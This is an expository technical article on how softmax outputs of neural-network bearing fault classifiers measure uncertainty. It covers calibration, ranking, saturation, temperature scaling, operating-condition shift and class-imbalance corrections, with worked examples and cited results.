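# Softmax outputs as uncertainty measures in fault diagnosis, their failures and the alternatives

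## What a fault classifier's confidence is supposed to tell

Machine fault diagnosis uses sensor readings to determine whether a machine is damaged and, if so, which part is at fault. Much of the research concerns rotating machines such as motors and turbines, particularly the rolling bearings that carry their shafts. Bearing defects cause 40 to 50% of electric motor failures, according to *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues, 2026). An accelerometer on the housing records the vibration. A neural network trained on recordings of bearings in known condition then classifies each new stretch of vibration as healthy or as one of several faults.

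Most of these networks end in a function called softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Engineers commonly read the largest of these numbers as the network's confidence in its diagnosis. According to *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a class label with a softmax confidence is still the standard output, even after several generations of networks. Someone who sees "outer-race fault, 0.97" on a screen needs to know what 0.97 means to decide whether to stop the machine.

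### From vibration to diagnosis

A bearing has an inner ring, an outer ring, and balls or rollers running between them. A dent in the outer ring's track, or race, produces a small knock whenever a ball rolls over it. The knocks come at a frequency that depends only on the bearing's geometry and the shaft's speed:

f = (n/2) · f_r · (1 − (d/D) · cos α)

Here n is the number of balls, f_r the shaft's rotation frequency, d the ball diameter, D the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and α the contact angle.

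The number of samples in a window is a poor measure of how much evidence the network receives. For one of their datasets, Chen and colleagues cut bearing recordings from Jiangnan University in China into windows of 1,024 samples. The recordings were made at 50,000 samples per second and shaft speeds of 600, 800 and 1,000 rpm, so a window lasts about 20 milliseconds. In that time the shaft makes between a fifth and a third of a turn, and a dent in the outer race causes roughly one impact. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues also use 1,024 samples, but from a dataset recorded at 12,000 samples per second, so their window lasts 85 milliseconds and covers about two and a half turns.

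The program first normalises each window by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes the overall loudness and keeps the shape. An encoder, which makes up most of the network, then turns the waveform into a list of features. Two more layers turn the features into one raw score per class. These scores, called logits, have no unit and no fixed range.

The Jiangnan data has four classes. Suppose that for one window the logits are 1.0 for healthy, 2.0 for an inner-race fault, 4.0 for an outer-race fault and 0.5 for a ball fault. Softmax converts the logit z_k of class k into a probability p_k:

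p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

with K the number of classes. The four exponentials are 2.72, 7.39, 54.60 and 1.65, and their sum is 66.35. Division gives 0.041, 0.111, 0.823 and 0.025. The diagnosis is an outer-race fault and the maximum softmax probability is 0.823.

That figure ignores how the remaining 0.177 divides among the other classes. Predictive entropy takes all of them into account:

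H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K)

The entropy H is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches ln K when all K classes are equally probable. In the example, H is 0.63 out of a possible 1.39, or 0.45 after division by the maximum. The two measures usually move together, but not always. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues give two outputs, (0.50, 0.25, 0.20, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125), with the same top two probabilities but normalised entropies of 0.840 and 0.875.

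The way these networks are trained gives a good reason to read their outputs as probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the true class. If the window above comes from an outer-race fault, the loss is 0.195; if the bearing has a ball fault, it is 3.695. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite the standard result that this loss is smallest in expectation exactly when the outputs equal the true probabilities of the classes given the input. But real networks train on finite data, and Guo and colleagues observed that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further by raising its confidence. The result also applies only to inputs from the training distribution, so it does not cover a fault that was absent from that distribution.

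### Three jobs for one number

The least demanding use of the confidence is to sort diagnoses of known faults so that a person can check the doubtful ones. Only the order matters here, and wrong diagnoses should rank below right ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed maximum softmax probability as the baseline score for this and judged it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For misclassification, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right diagnosis has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%.

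Softmax confidence separates right from wrong bearing diagnoses well. Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.983 on data from Paderborn University and 0.969 on the Jiangnan data. But Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other, and a good classifier's right diagnoses greatly outnumber its wrong ones. One of the Jiangnan runs had 20 errors in 3,516 test windows. With those numbers, an AUROC of 0.969 means that about 108 right diagnoses rank below the average wrong one, so an inspector who started with the least confident diagnoses would have to check many right ones to find the errors.

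A plant that weighs the cost of an unnecessary stop against the cost of a seized bearing needs more than an order. It needs 0.8 to mean 80%. This is calibration, which Guo and colleagues explain with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n predictions into M bins of equal width by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin B_m, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions |B_m|:

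ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

For example, a classifier might make 200 diagnoses that fall into two bins of 100. In the first bin, the average confidence is 0.95 and 90 diagnoses are correct; in the second, the average confidence is 0.72 and 75 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.03, so the ECE is 0.04. Because the ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, it doesn't distinguish the overconfidence in the first bin from the underconfidence in the second. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin and so shows the direction of each gap.

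Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that good ranking and good calibration do not imply each other. A network that is right on 90% of windows and assigns 0.90 confidence to every one has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 50%. Conversely, *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) imagines a model whose confidence never exceeds 0.001 in 10,000 cases but whose AUROC is perfect. A softmax over four classes cannot go that low, since its largest probability is at least 0.25. But a fault classifier that gave 0.40 to each right diagnosis and 0.30 to each wrong one would also have a perfect AUROC but poor calibration, so its confidence would be excellent for deciding what to inspect but useless for estimating the chance of a breakdown.

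Engineers also want confidence to drop on inputs unlike anything in the training data, which machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD). The usual measure is again AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar window receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Since nobody has recordings of truly unknown faults, a test typically uses a fault class held out of training. For example, the experimenter trains the network without ball faults and then tests it on them.

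Jaeger and colleagues separate new classes from shifts that leave the old labels valid. The distinction matters for machines because every diagnosis the network can give for a new fault is wrong, while its diagnosis of a known fault at a new speed may well be right. Yet an OOD test counts rejecting the known fault as a success, even when the diagnosis is right. The same test doesn't measure whether the score catches ordinary mistakes on familiar windows. An AUROC of 95% in a fault-diagnosis paper therefore means little unless the reader knows which two groups it compares.

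### Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar machines

Low confidence can have several causes, and they call for different repairs. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlapping classes, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Sensor noise is the textbook case. Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, trace it to the sensor's own circuits and to outside interference, and describe how it hides the features a network relies on. The Paderborn results of Chen and colleagues show overlap. Out of about 30,000 test windows, their network labelled 193 healthy ones as inner-race faults and 178 inner-race faults as healthy, but misjudged only 19 of the 10,037 outer-race windows. They explain that mild inner-race damage can look much like a healthy bearing. The strength of an inner-race signal rises and falls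 as the shaft turns, and some of the 16-millisecond windows catch it when it is weak and contain little of the fault's rhythm, so adding more windows of the same length would probably change little.

Longer input windows might reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so the label "aleatoric" holds only relative to a choice of input and model. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) illustrates this with two classes that overlap on one feature but separate when a second is added. The second feature also creates regions where the model has no examples, which increases epistemic uncertainty there.

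Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model lacks knowledge that suitable data would supply. For example, a plant might have thousands of hours of healthy running on file but only one recorded ball fault. Two networks trained from different random initial weights could both fit this record and still draw the boundary around "ball fault" in different places. Recordings of more ball faults would bring the two boundaries together.

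Domain uncertainty arises when the input comes from a machine, an operating condition or a fault type outside the training data. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues trained an ensemble of classifiers on the Jiangnan recordings at 600 and 800 rpm and tested it at 1,000 rpm. Accuracy was 40.64%, below the 50.03% they would have got by labelling every window healthy. Chen and colleagues included all three speeds in both training and test data and reached 99.47%. Speed does not explain the whole difference, because Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues used tree models and logistic regression on twelve hand-made statistics, while Chen and colleagues used a neural network on the waveform. The drop is still steep for a change in speed that an operator can easily make.

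Authors disagree about how to classify this last kind of uncertainty. Jalayer and colleagues count an unseen fault as epistemic uncertainty, which is reasonable, since recordings of that fault would remove it. Fakour and colleagues report that some of the literature treats "distributional" uncertainty as a third category, but they place it under uncertainty in the data. The separate name is useful for maintenance because more recordings of the known faults will not help with a window from outside the domain, and the sensible response is to withhold the diagnosis.

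### Why fault records are lopsided and incomplete

Machines are healthy most of the time, and operators tend to stop them soon after something breaks. A plant's archive therefore holds a lot of vibration data from healthy machines and very little from faulty ones, a problem called class imbalance. Public benchmarks understate it. In the Jiangnan data, 8,793 of the 17,577 windows are healthy and each of the three faults has 2,928, a ratio of three healthy windows to one for each fault. This ratio is possible only because the experimenters cut the damage into the bearings themselves. Jalayer and colleagues took exactly 2,624 windows from each of six conditions in the Case Western Reserve University bearing data, a widely used laboratory dataset, and few factories could supply data that balanced.

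The archive is also incomplete. It contains only faults that have already occurred on recorded machines, at the loads and speeds they were running at. Fault patterns vary with temperature, pressure and load, and *UBMF* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that diagnosis models in real use frequently meet fault modes or conditions they have never seen. A softmax classifier has no output for such a case and must divide its probability among the classes it has. A new fault is therefore labelled as another fault or, as Jalayer and colleagues note, as "healthy", which is possibly even worse.

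### Three criticisms of softmax

Lian and colleagues base their Bayesian method for imbalanced fault data on the premise that softmax outputs are a poor measure of uncertainty. They say these outputs "fail to distinguish between cognitive and domain uncertainty" and are "highly sensitive to minor logit fluctuations", which distorts the measurement. They add that the outputs "struggle to produce uniform outputs for OOD samples", with frequent overconfidence when the data is imbalanced. The paper gives all three reasons in one sentence, without citations, and does not test them individually.

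Lian and colleagues also do not define "cognitive". The word is very probably a translation, because the Chinese term for epistemic uncertainty literally means "cognitive uncertainty", and the English abstract of a survey in a Chinese journal, *Survey of trustworthy medical image analysis methods based on evidential deep learning*, uses the same phrase. If so, their complaint is that softmax does not separate a model's general lack of knowledge from the special case of an input from outside its domain. Just before this, they complain more broadly that traditional models struggle to tell very noisy data from unknown anomalies.

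A softmax output over four classes contains only three independent numbers, and none of them identifies the source of the uncertainty. An even split between "healthy" and "inner-race fault" could result from a window in the trough of the signal, too few inner-race faults in the training data, or a fault that was absent from that data. Fakour and colleagues add the case of an input that belongs to two classes, which for a bearing would be damage on both races. Softmax pushes the two probabilities towards 0.5 each, however clear the evidence for each fault is.

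Hendrycks and Gimpel had already made close versions of the points about logits and OOD inputs in 2016. They noted that small additions to the logits can change the output substantially because the exponential function grows so fast, and that OOD inputs rarely produce a uniform output. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, which is badly wrong as a probability. But in the same experiment, maximum softmax probability separated the noise from real digits quite well, with an AUROC of 90%, because the confidence on real digits was usually even higher.

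These criticisms therefore apply to different uses of the confidence score. Distortion from small changes in the logits mainly threatens calibration, since the cases may keep their order. Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs makes the score a worse alarm only where it raises their confidence to the level of familiar ones. How often that happens is disputed. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collected published AUROCs for OOD detection with softmax and found them mostly far above 50%, and a plain softmax score performed best overall in the image benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues. Even Fakour and colleagues, whose discussion is titled "Why Softmax is not Enough", concede that softmax does reasonably well with deep networks and high-dimensional data, provided that the classes overlap little. The Paderborn bearings do not quite meet that condition, because those with mild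 inner-race damage are mistaken for healthy ones.

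## How softmax responds to changes in the logits

Other researchers besides Lian and colleagues claim that softmax is highly sensitive to small logit fluctuations. Taha, Hennig and Knoth (2022), in *Confidence estimation of classification based on the distribution of the neural network*, attribute this sensitivity to the exponential function and therefore calculate confidence directly from the logits. The claim is easy to test because calculus gives the exact effect of a small change in any logit.

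### How far one logit can move a probability

Write S for the sum of the exponentials, so that p_i = exp(z_i)/S. Raising z_i increases both the numerator and S, while raising another logit z_j increases only S. The quotient rule then gives

∂p_i/∂z_j = p_i(δ_ij − p_j)

where δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same class and 0 otherwise. The matrix of all these derivatives is the Jacobian of softmax. A class's own logit therefore acts on its probability with strength p_i(1 − p_i), which is largest at p_i = 0.5, where it equals 1/4. Moving one logit by ε moves its probability by at most ε/4, however many classes there are.

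The logits (2, 1, 0) give the top class a probability of 0.665. Raising its logit to 2.1 increases the probability to 0.687. This increase of 0.022 is just under 0.025, the maximum for a 0.1 increase in one logit.

Noise usually moves all the logits at once. If each can shift by up to ε, the worst case for class i raises z_i by ε and lowers all the others by ε. For small ε, this changes p_i by about 2p_i(1 − p_i)ε, which is at most ε/2. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the same factor of 1/2 holds for every ℓp norm, a family of measures of size that includes Euclidean distance, so two softmax outputs are never further apart than half the distance between their logits. The proof bounds the row and column sums of the Jacobian, as above, and uses an interpolation inequality to extend the bound to the other norms.

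Many earlier papers assumed a factor of 1, and one reported 1/4. Nair also showed that no factor smaller than 1/2 holds for all logits. With ten logits, two at 0 and eight at −20, a tiny shift in the worst direction changes the output by 0.49999995 times the size of the shift. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) also arrive at 1/2 in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

The complaint is therefore wrong if taken literally, because softmax shrinks changes in the logits. Scores computed directly from the logits are not necessarily steadier. One of the two scores that Taha and colleagues propose divides the difference between the two largest logits by the absolute value of their sum. For logits of (2, 1, 0) this score is 0.333, and raising the top logit to 2.1 increases it by 0.022 to 0.355, the same increase as for softmax. The score also changes when the same constant is added to every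 logit, which does not affect softmax. Adding 10 to each of (2, 1, 0) cuts the score from 0.333 to 0.043.

### Odds and saturation

The complaint does hold for odds. The ratio p_i/p_j equals exp(z_i − z_j), so raising z_i by ε multiplies the odds of class i against every other class by e^ε. The odds rise by 10.5% when ε is 0.1 and by a factor of 2.7 when ε is 1, whether the class starts at a probability of 50% or 99.99%.

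Some maintenance decisions depend on small differences in fault probability. If a seized bearing costs 10,000 times as much as an inspection, an inspection pays for itself once the probability of a fault exceeds 0.0001. Fault probabilities of 0.00005 and 0.00015, whose logits differ by only 1.1, therefore require different actions, although a screen would show both as "healthy, 1.00".

For two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the logits:

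| Logit gap | Confidence | Gain in confidence if the gap grows by 0.1 | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.010 | 0.365 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0006 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000004 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.0000000002 | 0.00000004 |

Softmax hardly reacts to changes in the logits near certainty, which is known as saturation. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) makes the opposite criticism to Lian and colleagues, that softmax lacks sensitivity to increases in the largest logit at limited decimal precision. Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, cannot register an addition to 1 smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸. When the gap between the two largest logits exceeds about 17, the runner-up's exponential falls below that limit and the program returns a confidence of exactly 1. In half precision, which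 some small devices use to save memory, this happens at a gap of about 8.

Entropy thresholds can lie deep in this compressed region. For a large gap g between the logits of two classes, the entropy is approximately (1 + g)e^(−g). An entropy of 0.0001 corresponds to a gap of about 11.8 and a confidence of 0.99999. Reducing the gap by 0.75 doubles the entropy but changes the confidence only in the sixth decimal place. Jalayer and colleagues arrived at a threshold of 0.0001 for some of their ensembles. With a threshold that low, modest changes in the logits determine whether the system accepts a diagnosis, so the worry of Lian and colleagues is justified here. Their own method has the same problem, since it uses the entropy of the predicted class probabilities to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

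Saturation explains little of softmax's failure on unfamiliar inputs, according to *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, but it can still spoil a ranking, and anyone with access to the logits can check for it. For each validation window, calculate in double precision

g = z_max − ln Σ exp(z_k)

where the sum runs over every class except the top one. This g generalises the two-class gap, and the exact confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Then run the same windows through the deployed program and count how many receive a confidence of exactly 1. If 30% of them do, the program cannot rank that 30% among themselves, and an error hidden there looks as safe as any correct diagnosis.

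Ranking by g, or by the sum of the other classes' probabilities, avoids this problem because single precision stores small numbers accurately, even those that would be lost to rounding if added to 1. Predictive entropy also benefits, since at a gap of 20 rounding makes it about 5% too small but preserves the order. Code that raises every probability below a floor such as 10⁻⁷ to that floor loses this advantage.

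### Sensitivity in the layers before softmax

The bound of 1/2 covers only the last step, from logits to probabilities, but a fault classifier's input is vibration. Luo and colleagues state that when functions are applied one after another, the sensitivity of the whole is at most the product of the sensitivities of the parts. If the network amplifies a change in the input by at most a factor of L when computing the logits, the probabilities change by at most L/2 times the input change.

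Small noise on each sample adds up over a window. A normalised window of 1,024 samples has a standard deviation of 1, so its Euclidean length is √1024 = 32. Noise with a tenth of that standard deviation has a length of about 3.2. If the network's Lipschitz constant L is 5, this noise could move the logits by a distance of up to 16, more than enough to turn a confident "healthy" into a confident "inner-race fault". Random noise seldom points in the worst direction, so the logits typically move much less, but how much less depends on the network and has to be measured.

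Adding recorded sensor noise to a few hundred correctly diagnosed windows shows how much g and the confidence change in each. If g changes by several units, the instability arises in the network, and replacing softmax with another output function won't fix it. If g changes by only a few tenths and the accept-or-reject decision still flips, the threshold is too close to certainty.

### Temperature scaling

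The exponent in softmax fixes how a gap between logits converts to confidence, but training determines how large the gaps become. With two classes, a gap of 6 always becomes a confidence of 0.9975, and whether that is inflated depends on how often the network is right when the gap is 6. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) calls softmax "notorious" for inflating the probability of the predicted class and attributes this to the exponent, but the exponent alone does not explain it. An engineer can correct inflated confidence by rescaling the logits and keeping softmax.

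Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for calibrating neural networks, does this with a single number T:

1. Train the network as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Run a labelled validation set, which the network did not train on, through the network and save the logits.
3. Find the T that minimises the average cross-entropy loss of softmax(z/T) on this set.
4. Divide the logits of every new window by this T before applying softmax.

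Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and as the temperature rises, the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K. A temperature below 1 concentrates the probability on the top class. Finding the best temperature means searching for a single number, which took Guo and colleagues about ten iterations and a fraction of a second.

Suppose a two-class network produces a gap of 6 between its logits on each of 1,000 validation windows but diagnoses only 950 of them correctly. Its confidence is 0.9975 but should be 0.95. A confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so the temperature is T = 6/2.94 = 2.04. In real data the gap varies from window to window, and fitting T makes the mean logit of the true class over the validation set equal the mean logit expected under the scaled probabilities.

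If a classifier is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in another, as in the earlier ECE example, a single temperature cannot correct both errors. Raising it reduces the overconfidence but worsens the underconfidence.

Within that limit, the method works well on familiar data. Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer network that sorts images into 100 classes from 16.53% to 1.26%. A network already well calibrated has little to gain. For example, the ECE of a news classifier rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%.

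Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, T. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. The order of the windows by confidence also stays the same with two classes, but it can change with more. For example, a window with logits of (10, 8, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.881 and one with logits of (3.2, 0, 0, 0) has 0.891, but at T = 2 the values are 0.724 and 0.623. An inspector who starts with the least confident diagnosis would then begin with the second window instead of the first. Anyone who adopts temperature scaling should therefore recompute the AUROC for misclassification as well as the ECE.

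The same freedom to rescale the logits makes average uncertainty a poor guide to how noisy the data is. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (Khandale, 2026) examines a formula that averages the smaller of the two class probabilities to estimate the error rate of the best possible two-class classifier. Khandale proved that changing the temperature can give this average any value between 0 and 0.5 without changing any decision. On eight image tasks, the average varied by factors of 56 to 980 while test error stayed constant. Very low average uncertainty in a plant's fault classifier therefore doesn't show that the fault classes are easy to separate.

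### Calibration when the operating conditions change

Guo and colleagues assume that the validation data and the later test data come from the same distribution. Suppose the machine in the example with 950 correct diagnoses out of 1,000 moves to a new speed, where the gaps stay at 6 but the accuracy falls to 70%. Because the fitted T does not change with speed, the scaled confidence is still 0.95, which is now 25 percentage points too high.

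Measurements on bearings show much larger errors. In *Calibrated Adaptive Teacher for Domain Adaptive Intelligent Fault Diagnosis*, Forest and Fink (2023) used motor-current recordings from Paderborn University, with 13 classes of bearing damage and four combinations of speed, torque and radial force. They trained on one combination and tested on another, for all twelve ordered pairs. A network trained at 1,500 rpm and tested at 900 rpm had an accuracy of 15% and an ECE of 79%, which implies an average confidence near 94%. When only the torque changed, from 0.7 to 0.1 Nm, accuracy was 78% and the ECE was 17%.

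Forest and Fink assumed that the plant also has unlabelled recordings from the new condition. A "teacher" network labels these windows, and a "student" network trains on the high-confidence labels. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. Training also pushes the features from the two conditions to be similar. Because overconfident wrong labels would degrade the student's training, Forest and Fink recalibrated the teacher in every training round from the 150th on, using labelled windows from the old condition.

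They compared four ways of doing so. Besides temperature scaling, they tried vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling, which also mixes the logits of different classes. The fourth, CPCS, fits one temperature but gives more weight to old windows that resemble the new ones. The averages over the twelve pairs, measured on the new condition, were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
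|---|---|---|
| Old condition only | 33.8% | 58.2% |
| Teacher and student, uncalibrated | 53.1% | 34.3% |
| With temperature scaling | 54.5% | 12.8% |
| With CPCS | 54.4% | 11.3% |
| With vector scaling | 49.3% | 30.7% |
| With matrix scaling | 46.9% | 34.6% |

With 13 classes, vector scaling has 26 parameters and matrix scaling has 182. In the examples Forest and Fink plot, both methods reduced the calibration error on the old condition more than temperature scaling did, but they did not reduce it on the new one. Forest and Fink conclude that the extra parameters had fitted peculiarities of the old condition. This is a good reason to prefer temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, in a plant where loads and speeds are expected to vary.

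The table doesn't show that a temperature fitted at one speed will work at another on an ordinary classifier. Forest and Fink credit the transfer to the aligned features, which an ordinary classifier lacks. Their temperature also influenced which labels the student trained on, so the rows compare different networks, not one network before and after scaling. Even with the aligned features and this training, the hardest pair still had an ECE of 28%.

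In one of their examples from the old condition, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 21.3% to 5.4%, but they fitted T on the same windows they used to measure the error, which makes the result look better than it would on new data. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) describes the safer procedure of fitting every calibration parameter on validation data and keeping the test set separate.

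Strong noise causes a similar problem within a single operating condition. A temperature fitted on clean windows gives clean and noisy windows with the same logits the same confidence, even if the network is wrong far more often on noisy ones. *A confidence calibration method for reliable fault diagnosis* (*Journal of Vibration and Control*, February 2026) addresses strong noise with input-dependent temperature scaling, which replaces the fixed T with a function T(x) of the window x. Two windows with a logit gap of 6 could then receive different confidences, for example 0.98 for a clean one with T = 1.5 and 0.82 for a noisy one with T = 4.

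The temperature function T(x) needs information about the window besides its logits. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) describes a method by Krumpl and colleagues (2024) that computes a temperature for each input from the activations of the network's intermediate layers. An input-dependent temperature still can't correct a wrong diagnosis, because dividing the logits by any positive T(x) leaves the largest one largest. If T(x) is fitted only to clean recordings, its values on noisy windows are extrapolations, so the calibration set should include labelled windows at the noise levels the sensor will encounter in service.

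## What imbalanced fault records do to the probabilities

Calibration can also fail when speed, load and noise stay the same and only the frequency of faults changes. Bayes' rule gives the exact effect of moving a classifier from balanced laboratory data to a plant where faults are rare, and a correction that needs no retraining.

### How class frequencies enter the logits

Let π_k be the share of class k in the training data and p(x|k) the likelihood of window x if the machine is in state k. The probability of class k is then

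p(k|x) = π_k p(x|k) / (π_1 p(x|1) + … + π_K p(x|K))

Cross-entropy training pushes the network's outputs toward these probabilities, so the network learns the shares π_k along with the signals. The corresponding logits are z_k = ln p(x|k) + ln π_k, plus a constant shared by all classes that cancels in softmax.

Even a network with poor features learns each class's share of the training data. Each logit usually contains a trainable constant, its bias. The derivative of the average loss with respect to that bias is the class's average predicted probability minus its share, and training pushes this difference towards zero.

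Suppose a vibration pattern occurs in 50% of faulty windows and 1% of healthy ones. Among 10,000 training windows with 1% faults, 50 faulty and 99 healthy windows show the pattern, so the network learns a fault probability of 50/149, or 34%. If half of the 10,000 windows are faulty instead, 2,500 faulty and 50 healthy ones show it, and the network learns 98%. Each probability is correct for a machine whose windows are faulty as often as those in the training data.

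Moving from one base rate to another takes one addition per class:

z_k′ = z_k + ln(π_k,plant / π_k,train)

The balanced network's fault logit exceeds its healthy logit by ln 50 = 3.91. For a plant with 1% faults, the correction adds ln(0.01/0.5) = −3.91 to the fault logit and ln(0.99/0.5) = 0.68 to the healthy one. The difference becomes −0.68, which gives the correct fault probability of 34%.

The correction can change the diagnosis. In the earlier four-class example, the logits 1.0, 2.0, 4.0 and 0.5 gave an outer-race fault a probability of 0.823. Half the Jiangnan windows are healthy and a sixth show each fault. For a plant where 97% of windows are healthy and 1% show each fault, the correction adds 0.66 to the healthy logit and subtracts 2.81 from each fault logit. The probability of "healthy" rises from 0.041 to 0.58, and that of an outer-race fault falls to 0.36. The diagnosis is now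 "healthy", but a 42% chance of some fault would still justify an inspection in most plants.

Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because it never changes the top class, so it could not bring the 98% below 50%. If the network is also overconfident, the engineer should first fit the temperature on data with the same class frequencies as the training set, then add the log ratios.

The correction assumes that each state produces the same signals in the plant as in the training data, and that the plant's fault rate is known. The second assumption is often the weaker one. If the true fault rate is 0.1% instead of 1%, the fault probability for the pattern in the example is 4.8%, not 34%.

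### Oversampling, synthetic faults and class weights

A classifier trained on data with 1% faults seldom gives a fault class the largest probability, so it misses many faults. Engineers often respond by balancing the training data. Undersampling discards healthy windows, and oversampling repeats faulty ones. SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates a new faulty window at a random point on the line between an existing one and one of its nearest faulty neighbours, usually chosen from the closest five. Class weighting keeps the data unchanged and multiplies the loss on class k by w_k.

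Oversampling and class weighting raise the predicted fault probabilities. Including every faulty window 99 times gives the same total loss as giving faults a weight of 99. The network then learns the probabilities that would hold if each class's share of the data were proportional to w_k π_k, where π_k is the actual share of class k and w_k is its weight. With 1% faults, a weight of 99 balances the classes and raises the 34% fault probability in the example to 98%. Subtracting ln w_k from the logit of each class k reverses this change.

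In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured the distortion in logistic regression, which is equivalent to a two-class softmax without hidden layers. In their case study, they predicted whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, training on 2,695 patients (518 with malignant tumours) and testing on 674 others. They trained models on the original data and again after undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE.

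Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that has to be added to the log odds to make the predictions right on average. It was about 0.05 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. Bayes' rule predicts ln(518/2177) = −1.44. They also simulated 24 scenarios with 2,000 runs each, and those results follow the rule too:

| Share of events | Shift predicted by Bayes' rule | Median calibration intercept after balancing |
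|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Balancing never raised the median AUROC above that of the models trained on the original data. In the tumour study, the unbalanced models identified about 30% of malignant tumours at a probability threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant cases in the training data, gave much the same result as balancing, correctly identifying 69 to 75% of malignant tumours and 74 to 78% of benign ones.

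In the simulations, refitting the intercept on the original data brought its median back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one scenario where undersampling left about 50 patients for 24 predictors. SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling also made the probabilities too extreme, which shifting the intercept does not correct.

Balancing the classes also worsened calibration in later work on real data. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained several kinds of model, including a neural network, on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080.

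Whether balancing the classes improves ranking is less settled. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by Kovács (2019) on 104 datasets in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC of all four classifiers tested, for example from 0.812 to 0.881 for a decision tree. The benchmark included neither a strong ensemble nor a tuned threshold for comparison. In their own tests with random forests and gradient boosting, Intharah and colleagues found no difference in AUROC between SMOTE and no resampling, and a tuned threshold balanced false positives and false negatives better than SMOTE did.

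Developers of methods for imbalanced learning have mostly not examined the probabilities. Intharah and colleagues searched 76 papers on imbalanced learning, including one on a SMOTE variant for bearing faults, and found none that evaluated a method with a calibration measure.

The size of the distortion depends on the model. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and gradient boosting on five tabular datasets, with these averages:

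| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration with a fitted sigmoid | 0.021 | 0.848 |

Liu concludes that changing the data harms the probabilities but reweighting the loss does not. This can't be true in general, because repeating an example and weighting it give the same loss. A likelier explanation for the small effects of reweighting is that trees grown until each leaf contains a single class give the same output whatever the weights. A neural network that has memorised its training windows may behave similarly, so its probabilities may shift less than the weights imply.

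The base-rate formula did not correct the SMOTE models' probabilities. For gradient boosting it raised the ECE from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from scores to probabilities on held-out data, reduced it to 0.026. Liu suggests that interpolation changes the distribution of the minority class as well as its frequency. The same result would also occur if the trees' probabilities had never shifted to match the balanced frequencies, since the formula would then remove a nonexistent shift. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) supports the second explanation, because it reports that a random forest's average prediction depends on settings such as the number of predictors it considers at each split.

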